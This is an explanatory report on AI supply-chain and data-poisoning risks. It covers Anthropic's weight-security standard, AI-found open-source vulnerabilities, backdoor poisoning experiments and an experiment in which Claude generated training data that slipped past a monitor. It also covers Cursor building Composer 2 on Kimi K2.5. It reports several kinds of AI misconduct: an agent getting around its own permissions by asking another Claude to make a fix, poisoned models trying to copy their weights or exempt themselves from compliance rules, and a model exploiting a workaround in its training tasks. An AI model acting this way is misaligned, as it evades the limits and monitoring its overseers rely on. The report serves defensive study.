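Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the security measures it introduced with the model Claude Opus 4. Level 3 is a tier in the company's own scheme, which requires stronger protection for more capable models. The security standard for this tier aims only to protect model weights (the parameters) from theft by most attackers. It does not cover state-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic.

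Anthropic lists supply-chain attacks as one of six routes an attacker might take, with compromised libraries and doctored development tools as examples. Its countermeasures include dependency scanning, package verification and a build pipeline that checks signatures using SLSA. It names these in a sentence or two and doesn't explain how they work. This use of SLSA is consistent with Edher and Norman's criticism, because Anthropic controls every step of its own builds and can make each one comply.

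Anthropic limits how much data can leave the secure environments where it keeps the weights, and considers this its most unusual measure. A frontier model takes up a lot of storage, so under a tight enough limit, copying one out would take a long time and look suspicious, even if the attacker had already broken into much of the network. The limit would not stop an attacker from changing the model. For example, a malicious training library could drop every hundredth safety example without sending any data outside.

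| Measure | Against theft of the weights | Against tampering with training or tests |
|---|---|---|
| Screening packages before installation | Can keep out code that steals | Can keep out code that looks malicious, but not an honest mistake |
| Limiting outgoing data | Slows the theft and makes it easier to notice | No help |
| Requiring a second person to approve access to weights | Makes one stolen account less useful | No help once a bad library runs inside an approved training job |
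| Signing the company's own builds | Reveals a program that someone swapped after the build | Same, but a bad library inside the build gets signed with the rest |

Honest mistakes matter because security software is not designed to find them. A scoring library that counts some harmful answers as refusals would pass every check in the table, because the error is neither malware nor a weakness that a hacker could exploit.

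A broader passage in Anthropic's standard calls for securing the systems the company uses to develop models so that nobody can introduce compromised components. Some of the standard's controls therefore protect training as well, but the company judges itself on whether it can resist theft. An auditor's finding that it met the standard would be good evidence for a claim about weight theft, but a safety case would need a separate argument to claim that the training code is intact.

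Anthropic's more recent account of its development process, *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, is mainly about code that AI writes. In it, Clinton, the company's deputy chief information security officer, says Claude now writes about 80% of the code the company merges. One of the threats he lists is a poisoned dependency that a coding agent takes in as trusted input. Agents work on remote machines that can contact only approved internet addresses, several AI reviewers check each proposed change, and the company regularly scans its dependencies for vulnerabilities. Clinton does not mention Dependant or any approval step for new packages, though the company may well still have such a step.

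According to Clinton, a new AI reviewer starts by posting comments for people to approve, while staff test it by trying to get malicious changes past it. The same kind of test would supply the missing figure for package screening.

Clinton also reports a failure involving an agent that investigated incidents but had no permission to change code. After a model upgrade, it messaged another copy of Claude that had permission and asked it to make the fix. A human reviewer caught the request. Clinton concluded that the company should limit what an agent can reach, including other agents, instead of relying on the agent's instructions. LiteLLM's attackers exploited a similar weakness in October 2026, when an agent tool held a token with far more permissions than the tool needed.

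#### Google and RAND

Google's *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* treats datasets, pretrained models, training frameworks and evaluation as parts of the supply chain, alongside ordinary packages. To deal directly with tampering, Google combines SLSA with Binary Authorization for Borg, an internal control on which software may run on its servers.

In a presentation to a software supply chain meeting, Callaway (2025) called it infeasible for Google to secure even the open-source software it cares about today, because the effort grows at least as fast as the number of projects. He favoured building protections into the shared registries and tools, where one improvement reaches many projects.

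The most influential outside guidance on AI security, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), has the same narrow aim as Anthropic's standard. It covers only theft and copying of the weights, not data poisoning or the integrity of the model. RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts for the report, which sets out five security levels, from basic precautions to a defence against the most capable states. A later RAND report, on research know-how, is also about secrecy.

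RAND's requirements for outside software become much stricter at higher security levels. Level 3 requires an inventory. Level 4 requires a strict list of permitted applications and SLSA level 3 for all software in use. At level 5, a company may use only software it wrote itself or got from an extremely reliable source. A commentary, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts frontier companies at roughly RAND's level 3. Moving up one level would be a big change for a company with a software stack like the one Cesarano and Monperrus measured. XZ would probably have failed level 4's SLSA requirement even before the attack because its maintainers packed the release archives themselves. The same is true of any package its author uploads from a laptop.

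*Threat model*, part of a later draft standard for level 5, covers integrity as well as secrecy, including inputs that an attacker could use to poison or backdoor a model. The American think tank IFP wants government agencies to help AI companies audit their software and its dependencies. It estimates that the largest lab codebases contain billions of lines, several times the 392 million in the reference stack.

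### What AI has found in long-used open code

Screening new packages does not help with code that a company installed years ago and has trusted ever since. AI models have tested the assumption behind much of that trust, which is that someone would already have found any serious flaws in widely used software.

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which uses Claude Mythos Preview, a model particularly good at finding security flaws, to search important software. A public dashboard from Anthropic (2026) tracks what this model and other Claude models have found in open-source projects since November 2025. These were the totals on 2 November 2026:

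| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates produced by Claude | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The reported findings are spread over 680 projects. Maintainers had patched 12.4% of these findings, or 1.7% of all the candidates. The higher figure is the fairer measure of how maintainers have responded, since the lower one also counts candidates that had not been reported to them. The higher figure still includes recent reports that they have had little time to deal with, though.

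Outside firms checked only 1,862 of the reports. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 straight to maintainers without that check, and warns that they may include false positives. Many other findings that the firms have confirmed are still unreported because Anthropic and its partners lack the capacity to report them all.

The firms confirmed 94.2% of the candidate flaws they reviewed. That figure includes flaws that someone had already reported, and real bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix because attackers can't normally reach the code. The rate may not hold for the 31,590 candidates the firms have not reviewed, because the reviewed ones are not a random sample. Anthropic prioritises the flaws it considers most severe.

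AI systems run on some of the affected software. The published findings include flaws in the Linux kernel, the encryption library OpenSSL, and runc, a program that starts containers. Companies run much of their server software in these isolated environments. The runc flaw allowed a malicious container image to write files on the host machine.

Other companies' tools are finding old flaws too. A tool from the security company depthfirst found a critical vulnerability that had been in the web server NGINX for 18 years, according to Help Net Security's *depthfirst adds pre-install protection against malicious dependencies*. The flaw had gone unnoticed even though NGINX handles a large share of the world's web traffic.

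### Objections from VulnCheck and curl

*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares the dashboard with Anthropic's ledger, a public list of individual findings, about five months into the project. Garrity is a researcher at VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities. At that point Claude had produced 26,153 candidates, and the ledger marked 202 as fixed and 245 as withdrawn.

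Garrity doubted the confirmation rate, which was then 91.4%, because of the withdrawals. He also found that the dashboard counted 421 patched flaws while the ledger showed 202, and that the separate lists of public advisories did not match the ledger. He suspected that AI had helped compile the records and that people had not checked them enough.

One comparison of severity ratings covered findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them critical or high, while maintainers put only 51.3% in those categories. If Claude rates too many flaws as urgent, maintainers spend time on the wrong ones, and companies that use the software will misjudge which upgrades cannot wait.

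Anthropic has not answered VulnCheck by name, but its *About this dashboard* (2026) explains part of the disagreement. Some edits to a finding's details created a new entry and left the old one counted as withdrawn, so a withdrawn entry is not always a false alarm. Advisories are added to the public lists only after a disclosure period, so those lists should be shorter than the totals. Neither point explains the gap between 421 and 202.

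In November Anthropic also lowered three of its totals, including the number of reported findings, after discovering that many were duplicates. So Garrity was right that the records needed more checking, but his figures do not show that most of the findings were false.

Mythos's results on curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, were less impressive than the dashboard would suggest. According to Garrity, curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, said that of five reported findings, three were false positives, one was a bug with no security consequences, and one was a vulnerability. Even if the harmless bug counts as a success, the success rate was two out of five.

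Five findings in one project cannot overturn a rate based on more than 6,000 reviews. Stenberg also applied a stricter test than the firms did. The firms judge whether a bug is real, while a maintainer knows which parts of the program an attacker can reach and what the project promises to protect against. The maintainer's judgment is usually more useful to a company deciding whether its own system is at risk. The search found only one vulnerability in curl, which is a mildly encouraging sign about curl's security.

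### Whether old flaws should lower trust in mature code

Finding many flaws in mature code could mean that the code is worse than people thought, or that it is getting better. The answer depends on how many flaws remain, which the number found does not measure.

Suppose two teams independently search the same version of a library. One finds 20 flaws, the other finds 25, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so it probably found about half of all the flaws, which puts the total near 50. The estimate is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap, here 20 × 25 ÷ 10. Together the teams have found 35 different flaws, so about 15 remain. If only two flaws appeared on both lists, the estimated total would be 250, and more than 200 would remain. A long list of known flaws is reassuring only if further searches mostly find flaws that are already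 on it.

The estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. Two similar AI models would probably find the same easy flaws and miss the same difficult ones, which would make the estimate of remaining flaws too low. Anthropic's duplicates are of little use here because they are repeats within one programme. Garrity's count of 18 published findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them is more relevant, because other people had presumably found those flaws on their own. But nobody has published how many flaws those people found in the same code, so the calculation cannot be done.

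The discoveries do undermine the argument that code can be trusted because it is old. Eighteen years of heavy use did not expose the NGINX flaw, so long use alone should count for less as assurance than many engineers used to think. A thorough search of a particular version, followed by fixes, is better evidence and can make an old library more trustworthy.

So far, fixes lag well behind reports. In Anthropic's November figures, 4,458 reported findings had no recorded patch. Some are false alarms or bugs that maintainers will never fix, but others are real flaws still present in current versions. A company benefits from a patch only after installing it.

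Developers cannot promise that a large system has no known flaws. In a keynote to a security conference, Enck (2026) noted that contracts often require this and called it practically impossible, with AI tools adding to the large number of alerts. A safety case could make the more modest claim that the developer has searched a named version for flaws, that it knows which findings are still open, and that an attacker cannot reach those flaws in this system. Each part of that claim is checkable, and the last part must be checked again whenever the system changes.

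### Accidental flaws and planted ones

Bug-finding mostly produces evidence about mistakes. In a conference talk, Nemo quotes the programmer Russ Cox, who defines a supply chain attack as the "insertion of nefarious code into trusted software before delivery". A supply chain vulnerability, in Cox's terms, is an exploitable weakness that a third-party component brings into trusted software. The NGINX flaw was, as far as anyone knows, an accidental vulnerability of this kind, while XZ and LiteLLM were attacks.

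A clean scan is much weaker evidence against planted code than against accidental flaws. Accidental flaws do not change in response to the search, so better tools will find more of them. A person who plants code can run the same tools before releasing it and rewrite it until the tools flag nothing. Most of the flaws on Anthropic's public list are memory errors, such as writing past the end of the space reserved for some data. The XZ backdoor did not need such an error, because it was carefully written code that did what its author intended.

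Planted code is also a bigger concern in open-source software than elsewhere. The Google Threat Intelligence Group judged that tampering with traditional software products remained rare in 2025 and early 2026, and that the handful of cases were mostly espionage against selected targets. It contrasted this with open-source software, where malicious packages are common enough that researchers keep a running count.

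Finding planted code requires different evidence, such as a comparison of the release with its public source or a record of what the package does when it runs. Depthfirst's screening tool runs each new version and flags unusual activity by publishers and maintainers. This could catch a stolen account publishing at an odd hour, but it would be less likely to catch a patient insider like Jia Tan in the XZ case.

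An attacker can plant a flaw that looks like an ordinary programming mistake, such as a missing check on the length of an input. An AI search might well find it, and the maintainer would fix it like any other bug. But nobody would learn that the flaw was deliberate or think to examine the same contributor's other changes.

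## The 250-document poisoning experiment and the safety of open datasets

An attacker can plant hidden behaviour in an AI model without access to its code, by publishing text where web crawlers will find it and waiting for a developer to train on it. This attack is known as data poisoning. A poisoned document contains no program for a scanner to flag, and after training its effect lies somewhere among billions of parameters. The size of training datasets used to look like a protection, because a few bad pages among billions seemed unlikely to matter.

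*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested that assumption. The researchers worked at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. Earlier experiments usually assumed the attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which for a large model is an implausible amount of text. The researchers instead kept the number of poisoned documents constant and increased the amount of clean text.

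### 72 models and up to 500 bad documents

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens (words or word fragments) of training data per parameter, or about 260 billion tokens for the largest model. They also trained versions of the two smaller sizes at half and double that ratio. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each training set. They trained every combination three times, which made 72 models.

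Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. A model that has learned the backdoor writes normally until the phrase appears in a prompt, and then produces gibberish. The behaviour is harmless, but the researchers could measure it without further training. They used perplexity, a measure of how improbable a piece of text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a successful attack.

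Models of every size reliably learned the backdoor from 250 poisoned documents, with perplexity rising by more than 200, but none did from 100. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack worked about as well on the largest model, even though the poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller. One possible reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the extra clean text.

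The "near-constant" finding is fairly coarse because the experiment tested only three quantities of poisoned documents. The minimum needed lies between 100 and 250 for every model size and could vary within that range. Better evidence comes from Anthropic's charts of the training runs, which show that the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter models both began to produce gibberish after training on roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents.

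The researchers also tested a more harmful behaviour during fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to comply with dangerous requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. The result was the same for GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. Fine-tuning data would be harder for an attacker to reach, though, because developers often commission it from contractors rather than collecting it from the web.

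### Larger models and more harmful behaviour

Frontier models are much larger than the largest model in the experiment, which had 13 billion parameters, and an attacker would want to cause something more harmful than gibberish. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that the result makes poisoning more plausible but does not show that 250 documents could teach a frontier model something as complex as leaking private data. Anthropic has a similar reservation and notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant behaviours such as bypassing safety guardrails.

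Later tests have mostly covered other attacks and other stages of training, rather than larger models trained from scratch. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* fine-tuned 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on data with a small harmful fraction, and found the larger ones significantly more susceptible. Size alone is therefore poor protection, at least in fine-tuning.

Poisoning can also target safety filters. Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, studied the separate models that Anthropic uses to block dangerous requests and answers. They found that a small, constant number of poisoned examples was enough to install a backdoor in such a classifier, whatever the size of its training set. In some conditions the backdoor also made the classifier less robust in general, which gives testers a chance to notice a problem.

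*Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* reports that the success of its fine-tuning attack depended on the percentage of poisoned data rather than the number of poisoned examples. Training on 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as training on twice as many of each. That comparison alone doesn't show that the number is irrelevant, because 2,000 poisoned examples might already have been more than enough.

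It is also unclear how much of a backdoor survives the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues did not test this for models poisoned in pretraining, the first and longest stage. They did find that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. They cite earlier work in which backdoors survived safety training better in larger models, but those backdoors were not planted during pretraining.

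Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found the opposite tendency with a different behaviour. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a rival, then gave them ordinary instruction training. The smallest model kept about 40% of the bias, while those with 709 million parameters or more kept under 15%. The figure of 250 documents comes from testing one simple behaviour in one set of models, so a safety case cannot treat it as a threshold below which a dataset is safe.

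### Data that changes between listing and download

An attacker also has to get the documents into a training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to do this, both of which exploit the time between one step of data collection and the next.

The first affects datasets that consist of links. LAION-400M, for example, links to about 400 million captioned images, which each user has to download, perhaps years after the publisher compiled the list. By then some of the web domains have expired, and whoever buys an expired domain decides what its links deliver. The cost of controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M (around 40,000 images) in this way was about $60, according to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of attacks on generative AI.

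The second involves snapshots of sites that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia. Volunteers may remove a bad edit quickly, but a snapshot taken before then keeps it for everyone who trains on that copy. Souly and colleagues quote an estimate from the 2023 study that an attacker could have manipulated up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used open training corpus.

A hash of the LAION-400M list would not have revealed a swapped image, because the list had not changed. To detect the swap, the publisher has to record a hash of each image when compiling the list, and users have to reject images that no longer match. They would also lose some harmless images, such as those a website has since resized.

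Graf and colleagues studied a simpler route, the comment sections on other people's web pages. They replaced existing comments in saved pages from Common Crawl with their own text, so they posted nothing on the live web. About 3.4% of the pages had comments. Text-extraction software kept 71.9% of the inserted comments, and 5.5% of those passed the filters that developers use to remove low-quality text. Together, these rates mean that about 0.13% of targeted pages would contribute a poisoned document to the final dataset, so an attacker would have to target just under 200,000 pages to get 250 documents into it.

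This is probably optimistic for the attacker, since some sites require a login and moderators delete unwanted comments. But it does show that ordinary filtering is little evidence of protection against poisoning. The filters removed more than nine in ten of the pages with planted comments, but they also removed nearly as large a share of the pages with genuine comments, of which 7.2% survived. They were rejecting pages for poor quality, largely regardless of whether they contained poison.

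### LAION-5B and the models trained on it

The abuse images in LAION-5B, the larger successor to LAION-400M, show what happens when a fault is discovered after a dataset has spread, although no poisoning attack put them there. LAION, the German non-profit behind the dataset, knew it might contain such images. A screenshot of LAION's public chat, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, shows a reply that the organisation had tried to remove them but could give "no guarantee".

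Thiel (2023) reported the Stanford Internet Observatory's findings in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. Most American institutions may not legally view child sexual abuse material, even to confirm what it is, so researchers rely on perceptual hashing. Unlike an ordinary hash, a perceptual hash is based on how an image looks, so it still matches after the image is resized. Researchers check these hashes against a list of known images kept by child-protection organisations, so the method misses new images that nobody has reported.

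The count of more than 1,000 images was therefore a minimum. The researchers had also examined only a subset of the files, and SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023) concluded that thousands more probably remained. Fortune (2023) pointed out that Stanford had scanned only LAION's datasets, so other public datasets might also contain such images.

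Removing the list of links does not delete the copies people have already downloaded. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset had abuse images too, "unless you took some extraordinary measures to stop it". Stanford asked people who had made smaller training sets from LAION-5B to delete or clean them. It also wanted an older version of Stable Diffusion removed from legitimate download sites, Fortune (2023) reported. Model-sharing platforms could stop offering that version, but nobody could recall the copies on people's own computers or identify every model built from them.

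Tracing works only if each user has kept records. A developer that stores an identifier and a hash for every item in every training run can quickly check whether a newly discovered bad image was in its data and which of its own checkpoints the image affected. It cannot do this for a checkpoint borrowed from another company unless that company kept the same records and is willing to share them.

### Harmful data that passes screening

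Developers also screen training data for harmful content before using it, often with another AI model. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this defence at Anthropic. They told a Claude model to write fine-tuning data that would make a small research model misaligned (acting against its developer's intentions) yet pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. They also gave Claude the monitor to practise against. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the misaligned behaviour in fiction and role-play.

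Voss (2026) reports in a news article, *Claude Safety Bypass Fooled Anthropic's Monitor Every Time*, that Claude produced nine datasets and got past the monitor in every experimental run. The effect appeared in two models, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and the open-weight Qwen 3.6 27B. Some of the resulting models tried to expand their own capabilities or drafted exemptions from compliance rules, and in a few test cases they tried to copy their own parameters.

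Anthropic's researchers call the game deliberately one-sided. An outsider would not normally be able to practise against the company's monitor, and the monitor is only one of several defences. The experiment therefore does not estimate how often harmful data gets through in practice. It does show that data can cause misbehaviour even when the monitor finds nothing, so a clean result from the monitor does not establish that the data is safe.

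Even a correct count of bad examples is a poor guide to their effect. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) examined emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad data, such as wrong medical advice, makes a model misbehave much more widely. In its experiments, one selection of 5% of the bad data produced misaligned answers up to 60% of the time, while a different 5% of the same data produced them only 20% of the time.

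### Clean data that strengthens a backdoor

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that diluting doubtful data with data known to be good, a natural response, can make matters worse. They told Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, always to answer in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the 5,000 resulting examples, which contained only numbers. Earlier work had shown that a model can pick up another's habits from such apparently unrelated data if both started from the same parameters.

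When trained on the 5,000 poisoned examples alone, the new model never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 clean number lists, which the original model had written without the instruction about German, for users with other names or no name. With these added, the new model answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Longer training was not the cause, because the same number of training steps on the poisoned examples alone produced no German. Training on twenty times as many poisoned examples, without clean ones, produced German answers at most 4% of the time.

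Clarke and colleagues propose an explanation based on two features that always occur together in the poisoned examples, the task of continuing a list and the name Michael. The model cannot distinguish which of them predicts German and associates it mainly with the task, the more prominent feature. Ordinary conversation has no lists to continue, so the German never appears there. The clean examples contain the same task without German, which leaves the name as the better predictor.

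They express this in a formula for L, the fraction of the trait that appears in conversation when the trigger is present:

L = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + qN))

P is the number of poisoned examples and N is the number of clean ones. q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants a and c describe how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively, and c is much larger because a name is a small part of a prompt. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, and P = 5,000, L is about 3% without clean data. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 76%. If the clean data are unrelated (q = 0), L stays at 3% regardless of how many examples are added.

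The same pattern appeared in other settings:

| Experiment | Trait | Poisoned data alone | With clean data added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists, Qwen3-8B | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Old bird names, Qwen3-8B | Writes like a 19th-century person | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Cheating on tasks, Qwen3-8B | Gives misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Handwritten digits, small image classifier | Reads marked digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

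The third experiment matters most for safety. Its poisoned examples showed an assistant cheating on a test under a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) that told it to. Developers sometimes use such prompts in training, hoping the model will cheat only when told to. After training on these examples mixed with clean ones, the model's rate of misaligned answers rose to 15.7% under that prompt. Under a normal assistant prompt the rate was 4.5%, almost the same as the 4.3% for the model without this training, so an evaluation with normal prompts would have missed the problem.

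This result may be compatible with the 250-document study, even though the amount of clean data hardly mattered there. Souly and colleagues never trained on poisoned documents alone, so their models always had clean text for contrast. The percentage-based attack in *Phantom Transfer* is harder to reconcile with these results, and researchers have no rule yet for predicting which pattern a given poison will follow.

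Clarke and colleagues used small models and poison they made themselves, and did not test pretraining. Nobody knows whether the effect occurs in a frontier developer's training. But their result exposes a flaw in a common way of checking data. Suppose a developer buys a dataset, trains a small model on it as a test, sees nothing wrong and adds it to its own data in the same format. The final model could have a backdoor even if the test was accurate. A better test would be to train on the full mixture and check how the model responds to prompts with features found in only one source, such as a particular template or name. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising such features before mixing, but have not tested whether this works.

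### Why a random audit would need 12 million documents

Some developers may prefer to have people read a random sample of the data. The rarer the bad documents are, the larger that sample would have to be.

Suppose a corpus has a billion documents, 250 of them poisoned, and auditors read a random fraction f of it. The chance that they miss any one poisoned document is 1 − f, and the chance that they miss all 250 is about (1 − f)^250. For a 95% chance that the sample includes at least one, (1 − f)^250 must be at most 0.05, so f must be at least 1 − 0.05^(1/250), or about 1.2%.

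That is about 12 million documents. At one minute each and 2,000 working hours a year, the job would take one person almost a century. The sample would contain about three poisoned documents on average, and the reader would still have to recognise one. If readers recognise only some of the bad documents they see, the sample has to grow in proportion:

| Bad documents in a billion | Chance of recognising one on sight | Documents to read for a 95% chance of finding one |
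|---|---|---|
| 250 | 100% | 12 million |
| 250 | 50% | 24 million |
| 250 | 10% | 119 million |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 3,000 |

A reader has practically no chance of seeing anything wrong with the number lists in the German experiment, so they fall below the lowest point of any such scale.

An AI model can read the whole corpus, so sampling is unnecessary, but it may still fail to recognise poisoned documents. If it also wrongly flags one good document in a thousand, it will flag a million of them in a corpus of a billion, and any of the 250 poisoned documents it catches will be mixed in with them. A developer could discard everything flagged, since losing 0.1% of the text is acceptable, but this would remove only the poison the model recognises.

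Defenders have an advantage because, as Anthropic points out, attackers must choose their documents first, and the developer can inspect both the data and the finished model afterwards. Finding even one bad document helps, because the developer can then search the entire corpus for others with the same phrase or from the same site.

### Claims that evidence about a dataset can support

Like the hash of a software library, the hash of a dataset supports only the claim that the files are the ones the developer examined. It has to cover the content itself, not just a list of links. The other evidence depends on this hash, because an audit of one version of a dataset provides little evidence about a model trained on the next.

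A datasheet is a publisher's description of how it collected a dataset, what the dataset contains and what it is suitable for. It can support claims about sources and dates if the publisher is reliable and someone has checked a few of the statements against the data. It is most useful for ruling things out, since a corpus frozen in 2019 cannot contain text written in 2025 to attack a particular model. Dataset entries in an inventory can record such facts, but they are no more accurate than the publisher's knowledge. For example, LAION's developers did not know what was in all five billion of their links.

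Filtering supports a claim about the kinds of content the filter has been tested on and the measured rate at which it misses them. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists an August 2025 experiment in removing information about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. Such filtering may strengthen a safety case even if it misses some documents, because a model that has read much less about a subject will probably know less about it. A filter with the same miss rate would be useless against a backdoor that needs only 250 documents.

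Random sampling provides good evidence about common faults. If auditors read 3,000 random documents and find no personal medical records, the developer can say with 95% confidence that such records make up less than about 0.1% of the corpus, provided the auditors would recognise one. A corpus of a billion documents could then contain nearly a million such records. That limit may be acceptable for a claim about privacy or average quality, but the sample provides no evidence against deliberate poisoning.

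None of this can support a claim that a model trained on public data has no backdoor. A developer can make a narrower claim about what would happen if the model had one, and support it with safeguards outside the model, such as a filter on its answers or limits on what it can do without human approval. Those safeguards have to be independent of the model's training data. If the developer trains the filter on text from the same sources as the model, one set of poisoned documents could put the same trigger into both.

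## Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5: building on someone else's pretrained model

A developer that builds on another company's pretrained model inherits the effects of training data it never saw. In March 2026, Cursor, a San Francisco company that makes a popular code editor, launched a coding model called Composer 2. It had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI. Cursor did not mention this at launch, and its customers learned of it from another user.

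### How customers found out

In its launch post of 19 March, Cursor called Composer 2 "frontier-level" and gave its price and benchmark scores but did not name a base model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). Within hours, a developer using the name Fynn had sent the editor's traffic through a debugging proxy, which shows what an application sends over the internet. VentureBeat reported that the model's internal name in those requests included "kimi-k2p5-rl". Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model, and it soon did the same for Composer 2.

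An internal name is weak evidence because a company can call a file anything. Other clues, such as a matching tokenizer, can also point to a shared origin. In this case, both companies confirmed that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called the failure to name the base model "a miss" and promised to name the base next time. In a statement that Willison reproduced, Moonshot said Cursor used the model through the hosting company Fireworks AI, under an authorised commercial partnership. Later that month, Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) named Kimi K2.5 and explained the choice.

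A customer in Cursor's forum thread *Share your experience with Composer 2!* quoted a rule in Moonshot's licence that requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to prominently display the Kimi name. The rule is about credit, and it doesn't require a product below both limits to tell its users that it is built on Kimi.

Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice-president of developer education, said about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 went into the base model and the rest into Cursor's own training. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) gives the figure as a quarter of the pretraining, a narrower measure that leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts.

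Composer 2.5 followed on 18 May. It starts from the same Kimi checkpoint, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*. The newsletter *Model Drop* (2026) puts Cursor's share of the total compute at 85%. Cursor has not disclosed the data it added, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Cursor also announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI.

Other companies have similar reasons to start from a Chinese model. Shortly after the Composer 2 launch, VentureBeat wrote that the most capable open models with permissive licences came disproportionately from Chinese laboratories, and that Western laboratories offered few alternatives for this kind of heavy retraining. It said many other AI product companies had probably made the same choice as Cursor, but gave no count.

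### What anyone has tested

Cursor compared three Chinese models as candidate bases, using three of its own capability tests. Kimi K2.5 scored highest on factual questions about programming, with 83.2%, ahead of GLM-5 with 79.2% and DeepSeek V3.2 with 68.9%. DeepSeek did best on the other two tests, which measured how well a model keeps track of a file through many edits and how well it predicts Cursor's private code. Cursor chose Kimi because it was strong overall and ran efficiently on the company's machines.

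Cursor later tested how Composer 2 follows instructions, handles vague requests and responds to interruptions. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* contains no safety evaluation and no search for backdoors. Cursor did report one kind of misbehaviour in Composer 2.5, which sometimes solved training tasks by a workaround, such as recovering a deleted function's details from a leftover cache file. Cursor's monitoring tools caught this, which is some evidence that the company watches its training, but a behaviour inherited from Kimi might never have appeared in those tasks.

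Moonshot's results in the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) cover coding, vision, reasoning and agentic tasks (those where the model uses tools). In 2025, Moonshot published safety tests of the earlier Kimi K2, using harmful prompts and common ways of getting around refusals. It then trained K2.5 from K2 on another 15 trillion tokens, so the K2 safety results can't be assumed to apply to K2.5. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine developers in July, but neither Moonshot nor Cursor was among them.

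The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has evaluated Kimi models released before and after K2.5. In November 2025 it tested Kimi K2 Thinking and judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release, though still behind the leading American ones. CAISI also found that the model agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when questioned in Chinese and 7% when questioned in English. This difference shows how a tester working only in English could miss a behaviour that depends on a feature of the prompt, though this behaviour is not a backdoor.

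In July 2026, CAISI and UK AISI tested the newer Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the best American models at cyberattacks. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw.

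CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes tests that would be more useful to a company choosing a base for a coding agent. They included hiding malicious instructions in emails and documents to see whether the agent would obey them. None of the public attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2, and it resisted CAISI's tailored attacks better than other open-weight models. Even these tests cover only attacks that the testers can write down and aren't designed to find a secret trigger that somebody else chose.

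### Malicious code in a model file

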